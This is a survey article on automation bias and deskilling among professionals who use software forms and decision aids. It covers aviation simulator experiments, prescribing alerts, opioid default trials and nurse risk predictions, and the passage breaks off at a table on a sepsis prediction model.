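# Automation bias and deskilling among professionals who work through software forms and decision aids

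## What automation bias and deskilling are, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Deskilling is the loss of a professional skill through disuse. Both ideas come from the study of factories and aircraft, where a machine did most of the work and a person watched it. They now apply to doctors, nurses, social workers, accountants and purchasers, who still make the decisions but use software to make them. Most of that software improves average performance, so its harms have to be weighed against that gain.

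Software influences a professional's judgement in two ways, through fixed forms and through decision aids. A *fixed form* is a digital form that the professional must use to record work or place an order. Its designers choose the fields, the options, their sequence and the default answers in advance, which determines which questions come up and which answers are recorded. If a social worker's assessment form has a field for housing but none for relatives nearby, the social worker will reliably record the housing but may not record a grandmother who lives next door. A *decision-support system*, or decision aid, gives the professional a warning, score, suggestion or recommendation about a particular case, while the professional makes the decision. Some software fits both categories. An order screen that opens with "twice daily" already filled in is a form, but the default also works as a recommendation,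 and researchers can study it as one.

### The terms

People who work with a decision aid can make two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on the system's wrong advice, for example when a doctor prescribes a suggested dose that is far too high for the patient's weight, even though the weight is on the same screen. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a nurse overlooks a clear change in a patient's breathing because no alert has appeared.

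An *override* is a decision, sometimes a wise one, to depart from what the system advises, as when a purchaser orders 400 units instead of the suggested 250. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a caseworker sees a risk score fail once and ignores it from then on, though it predicts better than the caseworker does. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, like a pharmacist who heeds nineteen sound warnings and dismisses the twentieth because it is based on an out-of-date drug list. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure these behaviours, adopts a definition that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, so someone who accepts all advice does not meet it, even if the system is good.

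The other terms concern what a professional can do without the system. *Unaided performance* is how well they do the task alone, for instance how many fractures a radiologist finds with the software off. Deskilling appears as a decline in unaided performance, as when an accountant who once worked out the treatment of a lease by hand can no longer do it after ten years of using software. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the task during training, as with a trainee who has only read scans with a suggested answer beside them.

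### From the control room to the cockpit

Concern about lost skill predates the experiments. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It argues that designers automate because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

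Bainbridge thought people were badly placed both to take over from automation and to monitor it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more than ordinary skill. Knowledge of how to run the plant also suffers, because people develop it only through use and feedback and retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Former manual operators ran the first automated plants, but nobody could expect later generations to have their skills, a problem now called never-skilling. She also cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. More fundamentally, if a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions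 than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to judge which of its decisions to accept.

Making operators fill in a log was a classic way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked in an aside that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Although she offered no data for this, it is a good reason to doubt that a completed form proves anyone thought about its contents.

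Her paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, working with NASA, ran experiments in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a final report to the agency, Skitka describes one that is especially useful because it had a comparison group without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed a message and an instruction for each event. Of 100 events, the aid gave a correct prompt for 88, no prompt for six, and a wrong instruction for the other six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

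On the six events without a prompt, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) and the unaided students 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent), even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Blind faith in the aid does not explain this very well, because the aided students guessed, on average, that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, while the report calculated the true figure as 94 per cent.

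On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, pilots behaved much like students in a psychology laboratory, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots of computerised cockpits, when describing their decisions afterwards, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.

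In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka added a second crew member, told people that they must verify every instruction, or put the word "Verify" on the display. None of these reduced commission or omission errors. Students who were taught about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching had no effect on omissions.

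### Measuring the net effect

A count of commission errors does not tell a hospital whether to keep a decision aid. For that it needs the system's accuracy, A, along with the professional's accuracy when the advice is right, a1, and when it is wrong, a0. The accuracy of professional and system together is then

team accuracy = A × a1 + (1 − A) × a0

For example, a professional might get 80 per cent of cases right unaided, 95 per cent when the system's advice is right (a1 = 0.95) and 30 per cent when it is wrong (a0 = 0.30). This is strong automation bias, because wrong advice lowers the professional's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.30. If the system is right in 90 per cent of cases, the professional and system together score 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, which is better than the professional alone. If the system is right in 70 per cent of cases, they score 0.755, which is worse. They match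 the professional alone when the system's accuracy, A, satisfies 0.30 + 0.65 × A = 0.80, which gives an A of about 0.77.

| System's accuracy (A) | Team accuracy | Professional alone | Always following the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.755 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.918 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still provide a net benefit, as it did in the flight experiment. On the 88 events with a correct prompt, Skitka's aided students responded correctly to 83.0 and the unaided students to 71.9. On the other twelve, the aided students got 5.6 right and the unaided about 11.8. Overall, the aided students gave 88.7 correct responses and the unaided 83.7. If each group had kept the same accuracy on each type of event, the aided students would have lost their advantage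 once the aid was right on fewer than about 80 per cent of events.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for cases that a court decides against a party who has not responded. Reviewers with the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some, and the gains from its correct recommendations outweighed the losses.

The table also shows how an experiment can mislead. The top and bottom rows describe the same person with the same habits, but a researcher who makes half the advice wrong will report a fall from 0.80 to 0.625, while a clinic whose system is right 95% of the time would see a rise to 0.918. Researchers have good reason to plant errors, because a system that is wrong once in fifty cases gives them few chances to observe a0. Such an experiment estimates a0, but the net effect in practice also depends on how often the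 real system errs.

Even a0 may not carry over from the laboratory to work. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites an experiment in which people agreed with a system about 75 per cent of the time when its stated accuracy was 60 per cent, and 82 per cent when it was 95 per cent. People who expect few errors may look for them less, so experiments with many system errors could make professionals seem more watchful than they are at work. Tajima also computes a minimum accuracy of about 0.89 for novice nurses on complex tasks, if errors are to stay below 10 per cent. This figure is illustrative at best, because the behaviour behind it comes from crowdworkers predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and the main model assumes that a nurse who ignores the system is never wrong.

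Comparing a0 with overall unaided accuracy, as the worked example does for simplicity, can mislead because the cases a system gets wrong may be hard for people too. The fair comparison is with unaided performance on those same cases, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) makes it. Showing people a model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had right. On the items it had wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The paper calls this asymmetry over-reliance, though people did no worse on the items the model had wrong than they had without help.

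To tell whether advice changed a particular answer, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both available methods. In some datasets, people answered before seeing the advice, so each changed answer was visible. In others, the analysis compared people who had advice with a control group without it. Asking for an answer first gives cleaner data about individuals, but it makes people think before they see the advice, which many workplace systems do not require.

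### When following the system is reasonable

If the system's accuracy is 0.90, the professional in the example would still do better by always following it, with an accuracy of 0.90 instead of 0.885. Yet most of their errors come from following it. In 1,000 cases, they reject correct advice 45 times and accept wrong advice 70 times. A researcher who looked only at these errors would conclude that the professional relies on the system too much, while one who compared overall accuracy would conclude the opposite.

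Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published work and traced it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, something the professional does not know when deciding. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often people follow the system when their own answer differs from the system's, and compare that rate with the rate of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Over-reliance means following the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would. A person who follows it at the ideal rate can still lose accuracy by following it in the wrong cases, which they count separately as discrimination loss. Someone who misjudges how accurate the system is may only need to be told its accuracy, whereas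 someone who cannot tell its good advice from its bad needs better information about each case, or more reason to look at it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes people who would have scored higher by deferring more. In the experiment, 240 lay participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right exactly 75 per cent of the time. The four groups, which saw more or less detail about the advice, scored between 62 and 67 per cent. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and more than two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The group with the most detail scored highest because it agreed with the advice more often, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it corrected fewer of the system's errors than the group with the least detail (35 per cent against 44). The experiment had no unaided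 group, so it cannot show whether the advice improved on the participants' own judgement.

Following a system that is usually right is therefore not in itself a mistake, and a commission error does not prove automation bias. Whether it shows bias depends on what information was available to the person. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges they knew to be infallible and could have caught each wrong instruction by glancing at them, so following it was automation bias however good the aid was on average. A doctor who checks the available information, finds nothing against the recommendation and accepts it has relied on it reasonably, even if it proves wrong. Much professional work lies between these cases, because checking is possible but takes time that other patients or clients also need.

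### Testing for a lost skill

A test for deskilling compares professionals' unaided performance before they start using a system with their unaided performance after months or years of using it. Ideally, it also includes a group who never had the system, since caseloads and staff change in the meantime. Performance with the system on is not enough to show deskilling, because the professional in the worked example, who scores 0.30 when the advice is wrong, might score 0.80 again if the system went down tomorrow, and would then have lost no skill. In never-skilling, people have no earlier unaided performance to measure, so researchers have to compare people who trained with the system and people who trained without it, on a task that both groups do unaided.

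Few studies do this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, finds that randomised trials support the claim that assistance improves detection, but only one before-and-after study, of colonoscopy, supports the claim that unaided skill declines. In older evidence from aviation, Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reported work by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner suggesting that pilots who rely too heavily on automation can lose the thinking skills they need when something unexpected happens. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise that research as showing that pilots' manual skills survive largely intact, while their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next gets worse. Bainbridge had expected manual skills to decline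 too.

Not every tool has this effect. Margondai and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. A missing skill does harm only if somebody needs it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, gives the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard and never learned to operate without it. It treats the older skill as unnecessary for them, but they need it when they have to abandon a keyhole operation midway and open the patient up.

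## Doctors prescribing through order forms and alerts

An electronic prescription combines a fixed form with a decision aid. Suppose a hospital doctor wants to order a painkiller. She picks the patient from a list, types the first letters of the drug and picks it from a second list, where drugs with similar names appear one above another. A slip of the mouse on either list selects the wrong patient or the wrong drug. The order then opens with a dose, a frequency and a number of tablets already filled in. She can simply accept these values, which she would have had to choose herself on a paper prescription.

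When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against information such as the patient's other drugs and allergies, and may display an alert. The alert can help her notice a danger she overlooked, or lead her to drop a drug the patient needs. If no alert appears, she may take that as evidence that the order is safe. To override an alert, she often has to choose a reason from a list. This gives her a moment to reconsider, but she can also click whichever reason closes the window.

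Many of the reasons on such lists are actions the doctor promises to take. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers 1,243 appearances of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". A hospital can learn from these answers what its doctors said they would do, but not why they rejected the advice.

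### An experiment with right and wrong alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of drugs to order, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. The students were supposed to leave out the unsafe drug and order the rest. A pharmacist rated one of the nine possible errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

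Every student did three scenarios without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. A correct alert appeared when the student ordered the unsafe drug. In the scenarios with incorrect alerts, ordering the unsafe drug triggered no alert, but ordering one of the safe drugs did. Students could have caught both errors by checking the standard drug reference built into the system, which each alert linked to. The experimenters told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference and follow it if the two disagreed.

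| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescribed the unsafe drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| left out a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students did much better with correct alerts than with no alerts, and much worse with incorrect ones. The same students worked under all three conditions, so differences in ability cannot explain the results.

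If both kinds of error count equally, the students made 0.57 errors per scenario without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with incorrect ones. At those rates, alerts reduce total errors as long as they are right in more than about two thirds of scenarios. That threshold is low, but it doesn't transfer easily to a hospital. Every scenario contained an unsafe drug, whereas most real prescriptions do not, so false alerts have many more chances to cause harm on a ward. On the other hand, leaving out a safe drug will often matter less than giving a dangerous one.

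When the students prescribed the unsafe drug despite a correct alert, they gave reasons such as "patient usual dose" or named the condition the drug was for. Students who overrode false alerts often cited the drug reference, which was the right reason, but some also wrote that the patient normally took the drug. Their decision was correct, but they could have used the same argument to override a correct alert.

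Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and complexity to increase automation bias, but found no sign that either did. In a third of the scenarios, a dose calculation interrupted the student while they were reading drug information. In another third, the list had eight drugs instead of three, and the student had seventeen pieces of information to weigh instead of six. The interruption may have been too easy to recover from, because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and the student had plenty of time. Students without alerts missed 45.8 per cent of unsafe drugs on the short lists and 48.3 per cent on the long ones. The short lists were already hard, so the longer lists may not have added enough difficulty to show an effect. These results give little reassurance about a ward where a deteriorating patient interrupts the doctor.

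### Checking without seeing

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examines a simulated prescribing system's log of every visit to its drug reference, excluding scenarios with interruptions. In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34 per cent of their time in it when they had no alerts, 27 per cent with incorrect alerts and 18 per cent with correct ones. Fewer students opened the entry for the unsafe drug when alerts were incorrect than when the system was designed to give none. Students who did not open that entry were more likely to miss the danger, although without alerts the link was clear only in scenarios with long drug lists.

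Among students without alerts, 35 per cent missed the unsafe drug despite having opened the entry that described the problem. With incorrect alerts, the figure was 46 per cent. Human-factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Overload probably doesn't explain it, because an earlier analysis by the same team found that students who missed the unsafe drug had been under less mental load than those who caught it. There was no such difference for commission errors. Many students seem to have checked only superficially and relied on the software to detect errors.

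The experiment gives good evidence that alerts reduced checking, because students met each alert condition in random order. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that reduced checking caused the errors. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Nobody assigned students to check more or less, and a student with a weak grasp of pharmacology might both read the reference badly and miss the error.

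A larger doubt is how far the numbers apply to practising doctors. The students were 24 on average, only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing, and their mistakes hurt nobody. Experienced doctors know many dangerous drug combinations by heart. When switched on, the alerts were wrong in half the scenarios, and no hospital would tolerate that from software it had described as highly accurate. The missing alert and the false alert also always occurred together, so the false alert may have distracted students from the unsafe drug.

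### Errors that the form makes easier

An order form can mislead a doctor even when it shows no alert. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a 750-bed American teaching hospital whose doctors had ordered drugs by computer since 1997. They interviewed staff, followed doctors and nurses at work, and surveyed 261 interns and residents. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

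One order-entry screen listed each drug in the units the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy bought 10 mg tablets, the screen displayed 10 mg, and some doctors ordered that amount, thinking it was the usual or smallest effective dose. In the previous three months, 73 per cent of the doctors had used the display to choose a low dose for a drug they seldom prescribed, and 82 per cent had used it to find the range of doses. They were treating a stock list as clinical advice. Nobody had intended the display to recommend doses, so presumably nobody had checked whether the doses it showed were clinically appropriate.

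Other problems came from the way the system divided up the work. Changing a dose and cancelling the old order were separate steps, so a doctor who did only the first could leave the patient on both doses. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, and 72 per cent of the doctors said they were often unsure about drugs and doses because they could not see them together. More than half had struggled to tell which patient they were ordering for. If a surgeon late in the evening wanted a drug given at seven the next morning, and the intern entered the order for "tomorrow" after midnight, the patient got it a day late.

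The allergy warnings are the most interesting case for automation bias. They appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, and doctors told the researchers that this late timing encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. So although the software added an allergy check, some doctors stopped doing their own.

Koppel and colleagues measured risks that doctors remembered. They did not count patients harmed or compare the system with handwritten orders, which have well-known dangers too. The system they studied had mostly monochrome screens that predated Windows. AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, had supported the study. Its director, Carolyn Clancy, cautioned that the study covered one hospital and one product and might not apply to the wider industry (AHRQ, 2005).

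Findings about the types of error have held up better than the percentages. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 medication errors, found that those involving ordering systems were commonly wrong doses, duplicate orders, or orders that never reached their destination. A cause could be assigned in only 31 per cent of these cases, so the analysis is weak evidence of how often the screen was to blame. Prescribers in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* described crowded drug lists, unsuitable default doses, and ordering steps so rigid that they could force an error. They also raised over-reliance on the system as a danger.

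### Changing one number

Doctors can choose the wrong drug for many reasons, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the order form. The effect of a default is easier to study because a hospital can change a single number and leave everything else the same.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a trial that randomised 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments rather than individual doctors. At some of them, new opioid prescriptions defaulted to 10 tablets, a quantity doctors could change. Across 21,331 prescriptions, the lower default raised the share written for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points, or about one prescription in thirteen.

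The effect is real but modest. Most doctors evidently had their own view of how many tablets the patient needed, or at least one that the default did not move past the cutoff. The trial found no significant difference in patients' use of health services, so it gives no sign that the lower default sent people back for more treatment. The result does not show better judgement, though, because a doctor who leaves 10 in the box has thought no harder about the patient than one who leaves 20. If 10 tablets does suit more of its patients, the hospital has made a better guess on the doctor's behalf.

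Much of the other evidence compares one place before and after a change. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) studied an emergency department that removed a default of 20 tablets, and *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, Riggio and colleagues, 2021) studied new presets across a hospital system. American doctors were under growing pressure to prescribe fewer opioids in these years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the default. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied a department that announced its lower defaults to staff. The announcement was itself advice, so it may also have changed what doctors prescribed.

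The most recent study has the same weakness in a milder form, because it covers only eight months, which leaves less time for other things to change. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared the four months before an emergency department removed the default quantity for its most prescribed opioid with the four months after, and found that prescribing fell. The randomised trial is still the better guide to the size of the effect, and it suggests that defaults change a minority of decisions.

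### Why doctors dismiss alerts

The students in the experiment followed most of the false alerts they saw, but practising doctors dismiss most alerts of any kind. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found that doctors overrode 79.8 per cent of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

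The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, stop giving them proper attention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding false allergy alerts can become a habit that leads doctors to overlook true ones too. This explanation is convincing, but high override rates are weaker evidence for it than is often assumed.

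Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts, of which 20 matter. If she reads each one and judges perfectly, she overrides the 80 that don't matter. If she reads none and dismisses 80 at random, about 16 of the alerts she overrides will be ones that mattered. The override rate is 80% in both cases, so reviewers have to check the patients' records to judge whether each override was justified.

Studies differ widely on how often doctors are wrong to override alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which 3.2 per cent of overrides were inappropriate and others in which more than 90 per cent were. The type of alert explains some of this variation. According to *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, in Becker's Hospital Review, a study led by Karen Nanji at a large teaching hospital judged about 60 per cent of all overrides appropriate, but only 2.2 per cent when the alert recommended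 a different drug because of the patient's kidneys.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in only one. They point out that fatigue ought to produce similar override rates for every type of alert, because a tired doctor stops distinguishing between them. If one type attracts most of the bad overrides, doctors may be misjudging that particular danger. In that case the remedy is to explain the danger better, and showing fewer alerts would do little good. They propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which few hospitals can measure.

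Some recent data look more like selective judgement than fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) concerns an alert that appeared when a doctor ordered certain painkillers for a patient whose genes slow their breakdown. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60 per cent of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 4 per cent (37 of 949) for patients who had not. Fatigue alone would not produce that gap, and the doctors probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would tolerate it again. The students made the same argument with "patient usual dose", and it is sometimes sound. But overrides were also more common when alerts were repeated, so habit may have played a part.

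### Acceptance and dismissal on the same screen

The same doctor can accept a pre-filled dose without reading it and, within a minute, close an alert without reading it. Neither takes any effort, and in both cases the doctor's response does not depend on whether the software is right, even though the first may look like too much trust and the second like too little.

How doctors respond to an alert probably depends a good deal on the effort each response takes. In the simulated system, a student could remove the drug without explanation but had to give a reason for overriding the alert, so obeying was easier. At many hospitals, dismissing the alert is easier. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that used three strengths of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they concerned,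 warnings 54.2 per cent, and reminders 1 per cent (517 out of 52,146). The levels also covered different problems, so doctors may partly have been responding to how dangerous each problem was. Even so, a hospital that looked only at its mandatory alerts, or only at its reminders, would misjudge how often its doctors follow the system overall.

A doctor who dismisses alerts can still make omission errors. She can close nine alerts in ten unread and still assume that the system would stop her if an order were really dangerous.

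### Attempts to cut alerts

Hospitals can easily do without some alerts. Doctors in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) ranked 35 types of alert used at their hospital. The two they disliked most had little to do with safety: one notified them that the pharmacists' deadline had passed, and the other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription of seven or more drugs. The hospital removed the alert about multiple drugs and another that only noted that a drug was powerful. Other alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant to make doctors verify a patient's home medicines on admission, but fired when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

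Many alerts are harder to deal with because they are correct but don't help the doctor. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), pharmacists judged most alerts accurate but many of them irrelevant to the patient. The hospital had set several kinds of alert to appear only when the doctor pressed a "check" button. This prevents interruptions, but a doctor who isn't worried about an order has no reason to press the button, even though that order may be among those that most need checking.

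The best evidence for cutting alerts comes from intensive care. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which groups of units switched in turn to drug-interaction alerts chosen for their relevance to intensive care. After the switch, staff gave 12 per cent fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to the summary *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*. Tailoring alerts can therefore make patients' treatment safer, at least by this measure.

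There is little evidence on whether alerts reduce harm to patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight controlled studies since 1990, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors changed their prescribing in the intended way, but did not significantly reduce the interactions. The estimated odds of an interaction fell by 14 per cent, with a margin of error from a 44 per cent fall to a 34 per cent rise. This is less surprising given that the students' correct alerts all concerned drugs that the patient should never have had, while few alerts in a real hospital are as clear-cut.

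## Nurses, risk alerts and the charting form

A doctor's drug alert concerns an order she has just entered, and she can check it against a drug reference. Hospital nurses more often get a prediction. Software uses the pulse, blood pressure and other observations they record to estimate how likely a patient is to get worse, and displays a score or an alert. A nurse can't check the estimate in a reference book. She has to go and look at the patient, and she usually has others to look after. The estimate also depends on which observations the charting form includes, so the form can influence her judgement even when no alert appears.

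### Predictions about ten patients

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They worked with no AI help, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. They could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for any other patient.

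Participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

These figures are changes in the quality of the ratings, not percentages of patients or of correct answers, so a drop can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose a nurse, unaided, rates an emergency patient 7 and a stable patient 3, four points apart in the right order. If misleading predictions lead her to rate both patients 5, she loses the whole gap, or 100 per cent. If she rates the emergency patient 4 and the stable patient 5, she loses 125 per cent and would visit the wrong patient first. Participants did make this kind of mistake, taking emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

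The figures also describe the two ends of a range. If an aid produced only predictions as good or as bad as these, and both percentages started from the same baseline, the harm would outweigh the benefit once somewhere between 31 and 41 per cent of predictions were misleading. A decent system should be wrong less often than that, so nurses might well gain on average. Morey and colleagues object to judging a system by its average, because many small gains can hide a rare disaster. That is a fair objection on a ward, where an unnecessary visit takes a few minutes but a patient can die if a nurse misses an emergency.

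The cases that misled the algorithm were ones that nurses without AI handled easily, so hard cases do not explain the errors.

### Why the annotations did not help

Designers often add explanations, hoping people will notice when a prediction is poorly supported. Here, annotating the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo told Ohio State University "swept everything else away".

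The bar probably had this effect because it indicated how worried to be, which was what participants had to judge, while the annotations only gave them material for that judgment. Annotations shown alone had a similar but weaker effect to predictions, so they were not a neutral check. Highlighting some of the data is also a form of advice about where to look.

Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and colleagues do not think the participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the software. If that is correct, telling nurses to be more careful will do little, much as telling students in Skitka's flight simulator study to verify every prompt did little.

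The experiment tested only one display, and the annotations might have had more influence if the bar had been fainter. Nearly all the participants were students, most of them undergraduates. They were monitoring patients remotely, whereas a nurse at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey and sweating.

### Judging wounds, and what experience adds

Practising staff were misled too. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 nurses and physicians to decide from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by too much moisture). Participants judged some photographs without help, then others with an AI recommendation. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that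 half the recommendations were wrong and that nobody had warned participants about possible errors.

The odds of a correct answer were ten times as high when the advice was correct as when it was wrong. For example, a person who gives two right answers for every wrong one with wrong advice (67 per cent correct) would give twenty for every wrong one with correct advice (95 per cent). Overall, the advice had no clear effect on accuracy compared with working alone, but half of it was wrong, and a system with fewer errors would probably have helped.

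Longer work experience multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.89, good performance without the aid by 2.44, and relevant formal qualifications by 1.40. All three effects are much smaller than that of the advice. Tajima uses the 1.89 to support the assumption that experienced nurses are less susceptible to wrong advice, but the figure combines accuracy under right and wrong advice, so it may only reflect that experienced staff know more about wounds.

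The earlier paper measured resistance to wrong advice directly, by counting how often people agreed with wrong recommendations and treating "not sure" as half an agreement.

| Group | Agreement with wrong recommendations |
|---|---|
| Certified wound-care training | 29% |
| No such training | 46% |
| Nurses | 39% |
| Physicians | 38% |
| Aged 39 or under | 38% |
| Aged 40 or over | 40% |

Training made the largest difference, although people chose whether to train, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The results give little support to the idea that nurses are more gullible than doctors. Nurses and physicians did almost equally well until the analysis adjusted for training and other factors, which put physicians nine percentage points ahead. The later paper found no significant effect of profession on accuracy.

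Morey and colleagues, drawing on other studies, write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake. The two findings are compatible if what protects people is knowledge of the particular task. Ten years on a surgical ward may teach a nurse little about macerated skin. If so, the staff who could gain most from a wound aid, those without specialist training, are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong.

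### A sepsis alert that was usually false

The researchers in these experiments knew which advice was wrong, but hospitals often do not. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic supplies record software to 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The patient developed sepsis in 7 per cent of these stays.

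In the Michigan test, the model had an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model's sensitivity was 33 per cent, meaning it flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, those rates work out roughly as follows.

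| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
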